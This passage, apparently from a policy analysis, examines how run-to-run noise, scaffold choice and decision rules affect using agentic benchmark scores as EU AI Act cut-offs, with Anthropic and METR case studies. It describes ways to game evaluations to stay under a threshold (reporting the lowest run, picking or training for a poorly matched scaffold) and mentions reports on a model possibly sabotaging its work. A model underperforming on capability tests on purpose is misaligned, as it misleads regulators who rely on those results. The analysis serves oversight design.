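Suppose the European Commission set a cut-off of 60% on the 50-task list that Hobbhahn and colleagues drew from SWE-bench Verified. The 60% is invented, since their proposal has no separate cut-off for this test. Here, an agent's true rate means its average score over many runs on this list with one fixed set-up.

As calculated earlier, a standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks grows to about 4.7 points on 50 similar ones. The authority can then designate a model whose true rate is below 60%, or miss one whose true rate is above it. Factories can make the same two errors when they approve a production process from a small sample. *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval* (2026) points out that the error rate of this kind of threshold rule depends on the true level and the sample size.

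An agent with a true rate of 57% has to score three points above its average to reach the 60% cut-off. For a single run, three points is 0.63 standard deviations, so if scores follow a bell curve, the agent has about a 26% chance of reaching the cut-off. Averaging ten runs cuts the standard deviation to 1.5 points. Three points is then two standard deviations, and the chance falls to 2.3%. The table shows the chance of landing on the wrong side for other distances from the cut-off, which is the same whether a model's true rate is above or below it.

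| Distance of the true rate from the cut-off | One run | Mean of three runs | Mean of ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 42% | 36% | 25% |
| 3 points | 26% | 14% | 2% |
| 5 points | 15% | 3% | Under 0.1% |
| 8 points | 5% | 0.2% | Under 0.1% |
| 10 points | 2% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

The bell curve fitted most of the measured scores well, but it is an approximation. Scores from a single run on 50 tasks can only change in steps of two points, and an agent that solves exactly 30 tasks scores exactly 60%. The agent with a true rate of 57% therefore crosses the cut-off in about 34% of single runs if the law covers models that score "at least 60%", and in about 20% if it requires "more than 60%". The error rate also depends on how noisy the agent's scores are. Devstral-2 with nano-agent was steadier than the agent assumed here, and with its level of noise the plain bell-curve calculation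 gives 19% instead of 26%.

The share of models an authority would misclassify depends on how many have true rates near the cut-off. If true rates were spread evenly between 40% and 80%, the authority would misclassify about 9% of models using single runs and about 3% using ten-run averages. If they all lay between 55% and 65%, the figures would be 31% and 12%.

These error rates apply to a rule about these particular 50 tasks. Repeating the test helps much less if the rule is about programming ability in general. If an agent would solve 57% of all such tasks and were tested on a newly drawn list of 50, a single run would reach 60% about 33% of the time, and the mean of ten runs on that same list would do so about 29% of the time.

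### Reporting only the lowest run

The law should cover a model with a true rate of 63%, but a single run would fall below the 60% cut-off about 26% of the time. A provider that wants to avoid the duty could make three runs and report only the lowest. The probability that all three reach 60% is 0.74 × 0.74 × 0.74, or about 40%, so the provider would escape the duty about 60% of the time. With five runs it would escape 78% of the time, and with ten, 95%. Even a model with a true rate eight points above the cut-off would score below it 13% of the time if the provider reported the lowest of three runs.

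Hobbhahn and colleagues set no number of runs for agentic tests, so their instructions would not prevent this. A repeat test by the authority wouldn't easily expose it either. The lowest of three runs would average 59%, and the authority's single run would average 63%. That gap of about 4 points would look like ordinary noise, because two single runs differ by about 5.4 points on average even when neither is chosen for its score.

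An authority could make the same mistake in the other direction. If it tested a model three times and kept the highest score, it would designate a model with a true rate of 57% about 60% of the time. Publishing every run makes both kinds of selection visible. *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, a public leaderboard for the 50-task list, partly does this by showing the lowest and highest results for agents with several runs.

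### Why averaging cannot settle the scaffold

Suppose Devstral-2 had the same average scores on the 50-task list as on the full benchmark, 63.5% with nano-agent and 34.9% with R2E-Gym. With nano-agent, a single run would fall below a 60% cut-off about 16% of the time, and the mean of ten runs almost never would. With R2E-Gym, even a single run would practically never reach 60%. Averaging more runs would make both results more certain, but they would still put the model on opposite sides of the cut-off. Neither result is a statistical error, because the model has a different true rate with each scaffold, so lawmakers would have to choose which scaffold to use.

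A much smaller difference is enough to change the outcome near the cut-off. If a better scaffold lifts the agent at 57% to 62%, the mean of ten runs reaches the 60% cut-off 91% of the time instead of 2%. A provider can also use the choice of scaffold to stay below the cut-off. If its model scores 63% with one scaffold and 58% with another, it can choose the second, run it ten times and report every result, and the mean will still be below 60% in 91% of cases.

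Differences of this size are common among strong models. The official Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard includes six models that the Terminal-Bench team tested with two scaffolds each. The gap between a model's two scores ranges from 0.4 to 8.1 points and averages about 4. Gemini 3 Pro had the widest gap, scoring 74.4% with the plain scaffold, Terminus 2, and 66.3% with Google's own Gemini CLI. A cut-off of 70% would therefore cover the model if it were tested with Terminus 2 but exempt it if it were tested with Gemini CLI.

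The spread grows when different organisations do the testing. On the same leaderboard, GPT-5.5 scored 78.2% with Terminus 2 and 83.4% with Codex. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) lists 88.0% from OpenAI and about 81% from Anthropic, which used mini-SWE-agent. These four scores for the same model and benchmark span almost ten points. Machines, time limits or chance may explain some of the gap, but if the cut-off were 80%, a provider or an authority could cite a published score on either side of it.

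On the 50-task list that the EU proposal uses, Hardy and colleagues estimate the reliability of rankings at 0.99 for agents but only 0.54 for the models inside them. The evidence for the second figure is limited because only two of the 24 models ran with both scaffolds.

### How a swing passes through a weighted index

The EU proposal would combine the agentic tests with question benchmarks, so a swing in any one score would have less effect on the total. In a weighted average, the total changes by the swing multiplied by that test's weight.

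The proposal's worked example gives the four question benchmarks 26.4%, 25.1%, 25.1% and 23.3% of the weight and leaves out the agentic tests. Suppose instead that the 50-task test received 20% and the four question benchmarks shared the remaining 80% in their current proportions, with every score on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Change in the agentic score | Change in the combined index |
|---|---|
| One task more or fewer (2 points) | 0.4 points |
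| An average scaffold gap on Terminal-Bench 2.1 (4 points) | 0.8 points |
| One standard deviation between single runs (4.7 points) | 0.9 points |
| Devstral-2's scaffold gap (28.6 points) | 5.7 points |

Whether these differences are small depends on how close the models' scores are. GPT-4o, which sets the proposal's illustrative cut-off, leads Mistral Large by 0.3 points on the weighted average of the four question benchmarks. When those benchmarks count for 80% of the total score, the lead is 0.27 points. If Mistral Large solved one more agentic task than GPT-4o, it would gain 0.4 points and pass the cut-off. If all the models otherwise had the same agentic score, a gap between scaffolds as large as Devstral-2's would outweigh GPT-4o's lead over each of the six models ranked directly below it.

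### A line around the most advanced models

The EU's definition of high-impact capabilities refers to the most advanced models, so an authority has to draw a line between those models and the rest. The error table gives the odds that noise puts a model on the wrong side of a fixed cut-off one point away. Near the top of a leaderboard, the models just above and below the line are often less than a point apart, and both of their scores are uncertain.

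*Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) compared the ten best agents on each of three leaderboards. It found no significant difference between any two agents adjacent in rank on SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench 2.0 or OSWorld-Verified, which tests agents' use of a computer's desktop. On SWE-bench Verified, adjacent agents are typically 0.2 to 0.4 points apart, and the largest gap between them is 1.4 points. The paper's statistical test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 6.3 points.

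The crowding is fairly recent. In September 2024, the top ten scores on SWE-bench Verified spanned 19.2 points and formed three distinguishable groups. By September 2026, the top ten spanned 3.6 points and formed one group.

The problem extends beyond the top ten. Among 26 agents on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard, 24 of the 25 neighbouring pairs are too close to tell apart when the tasks are treated as a sample. The agents ranked fifth to thirteenth all score between 62% and 67%. Repeating the runs would not help much, because each agent's results are fairly consistent and the main problem is that there are too few tasks.

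Huang reached a similar result for SWE-bench Verified by a different method. Of the 45 pairs among the top ten, 39 were too uncertain to call or differed by less than two points, and only five had a clear and stable winner. Even those five are doubtful as a set, because testing 45 pairs at the usual 5% level will make about two look different by luck alone. After a correction for this, none of the 45 pairs still differed significantly.

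The mix of tasks can also change which agent leads. SWE-bench Verified takes its tasks from 12 software projects, with more from some than from others. Live-SWE-agent with Claude Opus 4.5 was one of two submissions tied for first place at 79.2%. When Huang gave each project equal weight, its score fell to 76.8%, and TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code took the lead at 78.0%. The law gives no reason to prefer either weighting.

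Faults in the grading add to the uncertainty. On SWE-bench Verified, stricter tests rejected 17.7% of the patches that the standard tests had accepted from the median agent, with a range of 10.8% to 23.2% across agents. Dong and colleagues found that this correction reversed the order of 8 of 18 pairs of neighbouring agents in the ranking, about as many as were reversed by deleting the same share of successes at random. Under the standard tests, 23 of the top 30 agents were statistically level with the leader, compared with only five under the stricter tests. An authority that defined "most advanced" as "not significantly worse than the best" would therefore have covered either 23 agents or five, depending on which tests it used.

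The standard also depends on whose records the authority consults. In April 2026, the ten best entries on SWE-bench Verified's own leaderboard had solved 76% to 80% of the tasks. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a leaderboard by an independent testing company, listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% on 1 September, followed by two models at 96.4% and 96.2%. A model that scored 85% would beat every entry on the first leaderboard but trail the top three on the second by more than ten points. Vals AI has retired the benchmark as saturated, but the benchmark would still pass the test that Hobbhahn and colleagues propose, because the top three models are more than one point below 100%.

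The top models also score close together on newer benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 67.2%, Gemini 4 Carbon 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra 64.1%. In Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), which uses the same scaffold for every model, the two leaders are 0.37 points apart, the equivalent of a third of one task.

Models with equal scores can still differ in capability, because pass/fail grading doesn't record how good each solution is. Dong and colleagues reran 13 Terminal-Bench tasks and recorded the quality of each solution. Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro were tied on passes. On one task, about optimising an investment portfolio, all three passed on every run, but Opus 5's typical program ran 10.9 times as fast as the reference solution, while the other two models' typical programs ran only 1.3 times as fast. An authority that saw only the pass rates could therefore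 miss a real difference between models tied at the cut-off.

### Most models are easier to classify

Agents ranked next to each other are the hardest to tell apart, but most pairs of agents are further apart in the ranking. Those 26 Terminal-Bench agents form 325 pairs, and about 77% differ by more than noise. In *DataTrace* (2026), a benchmark for tracing faults in data to their cause, the best and worst of seven models separated clearly, while neighbours in the middle overlapped. Huang found that all 66 comparisons among the top 12 agents on the Open Agent leaderboard were stable, although this was a weaker test because the leaderboard publishes only grouped results.

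*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a study of chatbot leaderboards, points out that the number of tied neighbours depends on which models are compared. A list of widely spaced models would have few ties, and an authority could place its cut-off in a gap between them. On Terminal-Bench 3.0, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 34.4%, Claude Fable 5 scored 33.8%, and the next model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 21.1%. A cut-off of 27% would be about six points above Claude Opus 4.8 and about seven below Claude Fable 5. With five runs of the 74 tasks, the standard deviation due to chance would be less than two points, so chance would very rarely move any of the three models across the cut-off.

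The harder tasks helped create that gap. On version 2.1, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 were only 4.9 points apart. But the top two remained level on version 3.0, and the next release from any developer could score within the gap.

A basket of benchmarks also removes some noise, because chance errors on different tests partly cancel out. If each question benchmark in the hypothetical index above had an independent standard deviation of one point, the whole index would have a standard deviation of about 1.0 points, compared with 4.7 for the agentic test alone. A weighted average also shrinks real differences, so a model that is five points better on agentic tasks but no better elsewhere would score only one point higher on the index. The basket helps most when one model is better on all the tests. In the proposal's example, o3-mini would lead GPT-4o by more than 16 points before counting the agentic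 test, almost three times the effect of Devstral-2's scaffold gap.

Hardy and colleagues estimate that spreading the same total number of agentic tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of model rankings from about 0.44 to 0.75. That gain applies to rankings across varied work, not to the scores compared with a fixed cut-off.

So noise is unlikely to put a model on the wrong side if it is far from the cut-off and the test set-up works. DeepSeek-R1's result in the EU proposal shows how a broken set-up can distort a score. The risk from noise is greater under a rule about the most advanced models, because that rule puts the cut-off where many strong models have similar scores. A developer whose models improve in small steps will also eventually release one near any fixed cut-off.

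### How wide is the doubtful band?

One definition of the band is the range of true rates with more than a 5% chance of a wrong result. If scores follow a bell curve, the band extends 1.64 standard deviations on either side of the cut-off. Set-up differences have no such distribution, so the estimates below add a typical swing from the first table.

| What the rule leaves open | Doubtful band around a 60% cut-off, 50 tasks |
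|---|---|
| Chance only, mean of ten runs | 57.5% to 62.5% |
| Chance only, one run | 52% to 68% |
| Mean of ten runs, and a scaffold effect of up to 5 points | 52.5% to 67.5% |
| The same, and a resource effect of up to 6 points | 46.5% to 73.5% |

The last row assumes that the scaffold and the resource limits push the score in the same direction. If their effects were independent and partly cancelled out, the band would be about 52% to 68%. A fair estimate of the band is therefore about ten points either side if a rule leaves the set-up open, and two or three if it fixes the set-up and averages ten runs. Weak elicitation would widen the band further, mainly by making capable models appear to fall below the cut-off. An unusual mismatch such as Devstral-2's would fall outside all of these ranges.

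The difference matters because many agents score within ten points of one another. If the cut-off were 75% on Terminal-Bench's version 2.1 leaderboard, two of the 13 entries would be within 2.5 points of it and 12 would be within ten points.

For time horizons, the band of doubt around a cut-off scales with the cut-off instead of spanning a fixed number of points. If every model's interval had the same proportions as Claude Opus 4.6's, a model with an estimated horizon between about 3 and 36 hours could be on either side of a 16-hour cut-off.

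## How could an authority test and designate a model despite the noise?

An authority could fix the test set-up in advance, run a 500-task benchmark at least five times, and apply a published rule to results near the cut-off. Five runs are usually enough to tell a model two points above the cut-off from one exactly at it. That rule determines whether providers or the public bear the remaining errors. The EU AI Act already allows the European Commission to weigh an uncertain score alongside other evidence.

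### What to fix and what to report

A rule should fix every test condition that a provider could otherwise use to get a low score. The tester can report the remaining conditions with the result so that others can spot faults and repeat the test.

| Item | Fix in the rule | Report with the result |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Released version, with safeguards on or off | Exact version, hosting company, any compression |
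| Benchmark | Version, task list and scoring measure, such as pass@1 | Tasks left out, and why |
| Scaffold and prompts | A named scaffold, or a method for choosing one | Full code and prompts, and the tasks used for tuning |
| Tools | Permitted tools, internet access and blocked sites | Attempts in which the agent looked up an answer |
| Machine | Guaranteed and maximum memory and processing power, and time limit | Share of attempts that hit a limit |
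| Token budget | Tokens, steps and submissions per attempt | Score at half the budget |
| Temperature | The developer's recommended setting | The setting used |
| Runs | The number, chosen in advance | Every run started, with the result on each task |
| Crashes | Repeat on a larger machine | Number and causes |
| Cheating | Count as failure | Number of cases, and the score under other rules |

The results on individual tasks are especially useful because they let the authority calculate the noise between runs and check suspicious parts of the test. Testers should register each run with the authority before starting it, so that the authority can tell if a provider leaves an unwelcome result out of the list of runs.

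Testers also need enough time. In the published history of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that some of its 2024 tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. The company lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work.

### How many runs are enough?

Suppose an authority designates a model only if the whole 95% interval around its average score lies above the cut-off. It also wants the test to have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of designating a model whose true rate is two points above the cut-off.

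The standard error of an average is the standard deviation between runs divided by the square root of the number of runs. For the whole interval to lie above the cut-off, the average has to be at least 1.96 standard errors above it. For this to happen 80% of the time, the true rate has to be another 0.84 standard errors higher, or 2.8 in total. Rearranging gives:

Runs needed = (2.8 × standard deviation / distance from the cut-off)²

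The middle value for the standard deviation in the KTH study of SWE-bench Verified was 1.5 points. With that value and a distance of 2 points, the term in brackets is 2.1 and its square is 4.4, so the authority needs five runs. Eight runs would raise the power to about 95%.

For the same figures, Bjarnason and colleagues recommend nine runs per agent. They compare two agents, and the noise in both averages doubles the number of runs each agent needs. Detecting a one-point difference between two agents takes 36 runs of each.

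The table applies the formula for a fixed cut-off to benchmarks of different sizes, using the standard deviations calculated earlier.

| Benchmark | Standard deviation | 1 point away | 2 points away | 5 points away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 tasks | 1.5 points | 18 runs | 5 runs | 1 run |
| 89 tasks | 3.6 points | 102 runs | 26 runs | 5 runs |
| 50 tasks | 4.7 points | 174 runs | 44 runs | 7 runs |

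The short benchmark doesn't save much money. Detecting a two-point difference takes 2,200 attempts with 50 tasks and 2,500 with 500, and the longer benchmark also measures general ability better. At $10 an attempt, the average AISI paid in its cyber tests, 2,500 attempts would cost $25,000.

The formula assumes that the authority knows the standard deviation. If the authority had to estimate it from the total scores of the same few runs, it would need about seven runs instead of five. Using the results on individual tasks avoids most of this increase.

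Before it sees any results, the authority also has to decide when it will stop testing. If it makes five runs, looks at the interval and makes five more whenever the answer is unclear, it has two chances of a false alarm. For a model exactly at the cut-off, the chance that at least one of the two intervals misses the true rate is about 8%, compared with 5% for a single interval. Widening both intervals from 1.96 to 2.18 standard errors on each side brings that chance back to 5%.

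Extra runs soon stop being worth the money. Going from five runs to 20 on the 500-task benchmark reduces the standard error from 0.67 to 0.34 points but takes 7,500 more attempts. In Anthropic's tests, changing the memory and processor limits moved a Terminal-Bench score by 6 points, which repeated runs under a single setting would not have revealed. An authority with money left after five or ten runs would learn more by trying a second scaffold or a larger token budget.

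### One scaffold or the best of several?

Testing with a single official scaffold costs little, and providers can use the same scaffold to predict the authority's result. It also formally treats every model the same. But some models work badly with particular scaffolds, as Devstral-2's gap of almost 29 points showed. A provider could create this mismatch deliberately by training its model on a command format that the official scaffold parses poorly.

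Taking the best result from several scaffolds makes it harder for a provider to lower a model's score on purpose, because the provider would have to spoil the model's performance with all of them. It also comes closer to what users can get from the model. But each scaffold adds to the cost, and a longer list will tend to produce higher scores.

Choosing the highest score also favours lucky results. If a model's true rate is the same with all three scaffolds, the best of the three measured scores will be too high by 0.85 standard errors on average. That is about 4 points for single runs of 50 tasks, but 0.6 points for averages of five runs of 500 tasks.

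The authority can avoid this bias by choosing the scaffold on practice tasks and then making fresh runs on the scored tasks. Trying three scaffolds on 50 practice tasks takes only 150 attempts. This is too few to rank scaffolds three points apart, but choosing the slightly worse of two similar scaffolds does little harm, and the trial would still expose a mismatch as large as Devstral-2's.

A short published list of scaffolds with this kind of trial seems better than a single scaffold. The provider could add its own scaffold to the list, since an extra one would rarely lower the result. If the cut-off is a reference model's score, the authority has to put that model through the same trial. Otherwise, only the new model would benefit from a well-matched scaffold.

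### Three ways to decide a close case

The earlier example used a 60% cut-off on a 50-task list. If a model averages 62% over ten runs, with a standard error of 1.5 points, its 95% interval runs from 59.1% to 64.9%.

An authority that acts on the point estimate would designate the model, because 62% is above the cut-off. An authority that requires the whole interval to lie above the cut-off would not designate it. An authority that requires only that the interval reach the cut-off would designate it, and would also designate a model that averaged 58%, because that model's interval runs from 55.1% to 60.9%.

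The table shows how often an authority would designate two models under each rule: one with a true rate of 57%, which should be exempt, and one with a true rate of 63%, which the law should cover.

| Decision rule | 57%, one run | 57%, ten runs | 63%, one run | 63%, ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate at or above the cut-off | 26% | 2% | 74% | 98% |
| Whole interval above the cut-off | 0.5% | Under 0.1% | 9% | 52% |
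| Interval reaches the cut-off | 91% | 48% | 99.5% | Over 99.9% |

If the authority designates models based on the point estimate, it splits the errors evenly between designating models that are below the cut-off and missing models that are above it. Requiring the whole interval to lie above the cut-off protects providers, but the public bears the risk from models that wrongly avoid designation. Designating a model as soon as its interval reaches the cut-off puts the burden on providers whose models are slightly below it.

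The choice of rule also affects how thoroughly providers want to test. If the whole interval has to lie above the cut-off, a provider with a model at 63% has an incentive to test as little as possible, because ten runs would raise its chance of designation from 9% to 52%. If the interval only has to reach the cut-off, a provider with a model at 57% benefits from careful testing, which cuts its chance of designation from 91% to 48%. If the point estimate decides, more runs help a provider whose model is below the cut-off and hurt one whose model is above it.

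An authority that does its own testing could abuse the precautionary rule. A single run produces a wide interval, which reaches the cut-off more easily, so an authority that wanted to cover many models could test each one fewer times. This is another reason to fix the number of runs.

Combining the rules would work better than relying on one. The authority could start with ten runs and decide then if the interval lies entirely on one side of the cut-off. If not, it could do 30 more runs and use the average of all 40. The standard error would then be about 0.74 points. For a model one point from the cut-off, the average would fall on the wrong side about 9% of the time, compared with 25% after ten runs.

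Vanschoren (2025) proposes a different kind of staged process in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, an external study for the JRC edited by Fernandez Llorca and colleagues. Models that reach a capability threshold, and models for high-risk uses, would undergo more expensive safety tests. Classification would depend on both capability and safety results. If the first stage flagged a model by mistake, its provider would face further testing but not necessarily the full legal duties.

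### A score as one piece of evidence

The Commission doesn't have to adopt any of these decision rules to use a score under Annex XIII. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, a designation should rest on an "overall assessment" of the criteria. (A recital is part of the Act's introduction and guides its interpretation.)

Suppose a model scores 61%, with an interval from 58% to 64%. That result might justify designating the model if thousands of businesses use it and its training took almost 10^25 operations. The same score might not be enough for a research model with few users. The Commission could also give less weight to a score from a poor set-up, instead of having to accept or reject it.

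The drawback is that providers can't easily predict the outcome. Two models with the same score could receive different treatment, and the annex doesn't assign weights to its criteria that would explain why. Publishing a test protocol in advance, with a description of how the Commission treats uncertain results, would reduce this problem without creating a pass mark.

Article 52 has no provisional status between designated and not designated. An authority that wants to proceed in stages would therefore have to do so before it decides, for example by requesting more test results.

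### How a provider can contest a classification

A provider whose model meets the high-impact condition can argue that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. It must present these arguments with its notification. Under Article 52, as the European Commission reproduces it, the Commission must reject arguments that the provider hasn't sufficiently substantiated, and the model then counts as a model with systemic risk.

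The Commission's non-binding guidelines of July 2025 explain what such arguments should contain. According to Technology's Legal Edge, a blog by the law firm DLA Piper, the provider must base its arguments on the model's capabilities, and showing that safeguards have reduced the risks is not enough. The provider carries the burden of proof, and the Commission has wide discretion.

An uncertain agentic score therefore does little to help a provider rebut the presumption based on training computation. If the score's uncertainty interval reaches the level of the most advanced models, the model may be as capable as they are, and that doubt counts against the provider. The authority should also look closely at the elicitation behind a low score, since the provider has an incentive to stop before finding everything the model can do.

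After the Commission designates a model under Annex XIII, the provider can ask for a reassessment, but only after six months and only with "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months to ask again.

Repeating the same test and getting a lower score by chance should not count as a new reason. Otherwise, a provider could keep testing until it got a result it liked. Discovering that the original set-up was faulty is harder to classify, because the fault existed before the decision even if nobody knew about it. The article does not settle this point, so a protocol that catches faults before designation would help avoid the problem.

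Progress by competitors is a stronger reason, because the Act compares models with the most advanced ones. Kinniment and colleagues estimate that leading time horizons double every 3.6 months, a rate at which they would roughly triple in six months. If the Commission designates a model that is barely at the frontier, the model could be well behind by the time its provider can first ask for a reassessment.

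The reassessment procedure covers only models that the Commission has designated. Article 52 provides no equivalent for models that the law covers because of the computation threshold and that later fall behind.

### Should a better scaffold reopen the decision?

A better scaffold released after the test can make a model more capable in practice without any change to the model itself. The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative at any time, so an earlier decision not to designate it doesn't protect the provider permanently.

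There is a good argument for reassessing a model when a new scaffold becomes widely available, because the law is about what people can do with the model, and the scaffold changes that. But the provider may have had nothing to do with the scaffold, and it can't plan if every third-party release might bring new duties.

The scaffold's maker probably wouldn't take over those duties. Under the guidelines, as Technology's Legal Edge describes them, a company that modifies a model generally becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. Adding a scaffold uses no training computation. The lawyers add that they have seen fine-tuning change a model's abilities substantially with far less than a third.

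A cut-off set relative to a reference model removes some of the difficulty, because a scaffold that helps every model equally leaves the classification unchanged. But if a new scaffold raises the reference model from 60% to 64% and another model from 57% to 67%, the second model moves ahead, and the earlier classification no longer fits the models as people use them.

It would be reasonable to reopen a decision only when the scaffold is publicly available and the change, relative to the reference model, is larger than a margin the authority has announced in advance. The authority could check this at the six-monthly reviews that Hobbhahn and colleagues propose. An ability that could cause serious harm before the next review would justify an earlier check.

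### When Anthropic could not rule out a threshold

Developers have already had to make decisions when test results were unclear. Anthropic's policy in May 2025 required stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), if a model had reached a capability threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" that threshold.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards before it had determined whether the model needed them. In its report on the decision, Anthropic wrote that it "could not rule out the need" for ASL-3 because Opus 4 had done clearly better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on key tests.

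The case is a precedent for handling doubt but not for using an agentic score, because its threshold concerned help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons rather than autonomy.

The safeguards included programs that check what users ask and what the model answers, and more than 100 security measures to protect the model from theft. The checks needed a moderate amount of extra computing and could occasionally block legitimate requests. But Anthropic could develop and test the protections before it was sure it needed them, and could remove them if later tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

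This resembles the rule of acting as soon as the interval reaches the cut-off. The main difference is that Anthropic imposed the burden on itself and its customers, while an authority would impose it on another organisation. A legal version would need a clear way to lift the duties, and six months is a long wait for a provider designated by mistake.

Anthropic responded differently to doubts about autonomy. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating entry-level AI research. But it said that confidently ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, and had promised to do the same for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. An authority could similarly attach a reporting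 duty to unclear results and reserve more expensive duties for clear ones.

### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

Some thresholds concern things that no benchmark measures directly. For example, Anthropic's July 2026 policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. According to Cotra's summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), overall progress would have to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI would have to be a plausible cause of the increase.

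METR spent eleven weeks on its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines whether this kind of acceleration is happening. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team studied performance data for released and unreleased models, training computation, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's own list of what it studied, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), also includes internal training metrics and forecasts for a future model.

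METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. The published part of the evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

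If the legal threshold for this estimate were 2, Anthropic would fall below it under a rule that uses the point estimate or one that requires the whole interval to lie above the threshold. Only the precautionary rule would treat the threshold as reached.

The other evidence helped METR judge what had caused the acceleration, which the index can't show. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, and judged more tentatively that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes some of the interviews. One researcher said AI help let staff try many more ideas, including experiments they would once have skipped because each took a day or two to set up. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

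This kind of evidence has its own errors. In informal polls, employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic report for relying on a staff survey with a small sample, coarse questions and problematic framing, and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. An authority that moved away from benchmarks would therefore still need a protocol with fixed questions and a planned sample.

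Outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusion either. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. A regulator could examine such material in confidence. But a provider contesting a designation would want to see the evidence behind it, and that would be difficult if some of the evidence came from a competitor.

The case also shows that a small difference around a cut-off can mean little. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Brinsa reports that METR calculated a rate of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version of the report. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic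 risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

By early November, Anthropic was telling investors that it might "imminently" reach the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity and without access to the redacted material, thought the company had already crossed it.

### Acting early or waiting for certainty

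Precaution wastes some money, because providers of models that don't belong in the regulated class would still have to pay for risk assessments, security and incident reporting. Large developers can afford this more easily than small ones. Repeated testing adds to the expense, and Bjarnason and colleagues accept that its cost is a valid concern for organisations with little computing power.

Precaution can also look arbitrary, because the practical cut-off depends on the choice of interval and the number of tasks. In the example with ten runs of 50 tasks, acting when the 95% interval reaches 60% means designating every model that averages about 57.1% or more. The cut-off would be 57.5% with a 90% interval and 56.1% with a 99% interval. With ten runs of 500 tasks, it would be 59.1% with a 95% interval. A legislator who voted for "60%" might be surprised that these choices decide whether a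 model at 58% is designated. Writing the practical cut-off into the rule would make their effect visible.

Waiting for certainty is also risky, because models keep improving. If the intervals for later models' time horizons are proportionally as wide as Claude Opus 4.6's, the lower limit will cross a cut-off about four months after the estimate does. Several new models could come out in that time. If a provider publishes a model's weights, the authority can't recall the copies people have already downloaded by designating the model later.

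An authority may also never be certain how capable a model is. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic lowered its confidence in its August assessment because its most concrete task-based tests had begun to saturate. Once a model solves nearly all the tasks in a test, the test can't measure how much more the model can do. A rule that required proof from such a test could fail to cover the most capable models.

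The right balance between these errors depends on how much harm each one does. If a missed model does M units of harm and a wrong designation does D, the authority should designate when the chance that the model is above the cut-off exceeds D/(D + M). Acting on the point estimate means requiring a 50% chance, which implies that the two errors are equally bad. Requiring the whole 95% interval to lie above the cut-off means requiring a 97.5% chance, which implies that a wrong designation is 39 times as bad as a missed model. The precautionary rule implies that a missed model is 39 times as bad as a wrong designation.

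These figures are calculated as if the authority knew nothing about the model except its score. Based on them, both interval rules seem too extreme for most duties. If missing a model were four times as bad as designating one wrongly, the required chance would be 20%, and with ten runs of the 50-task list the authority should designate any model that averages at least 58.7%. For a duty as light as filing a report, both numbers could be lower.
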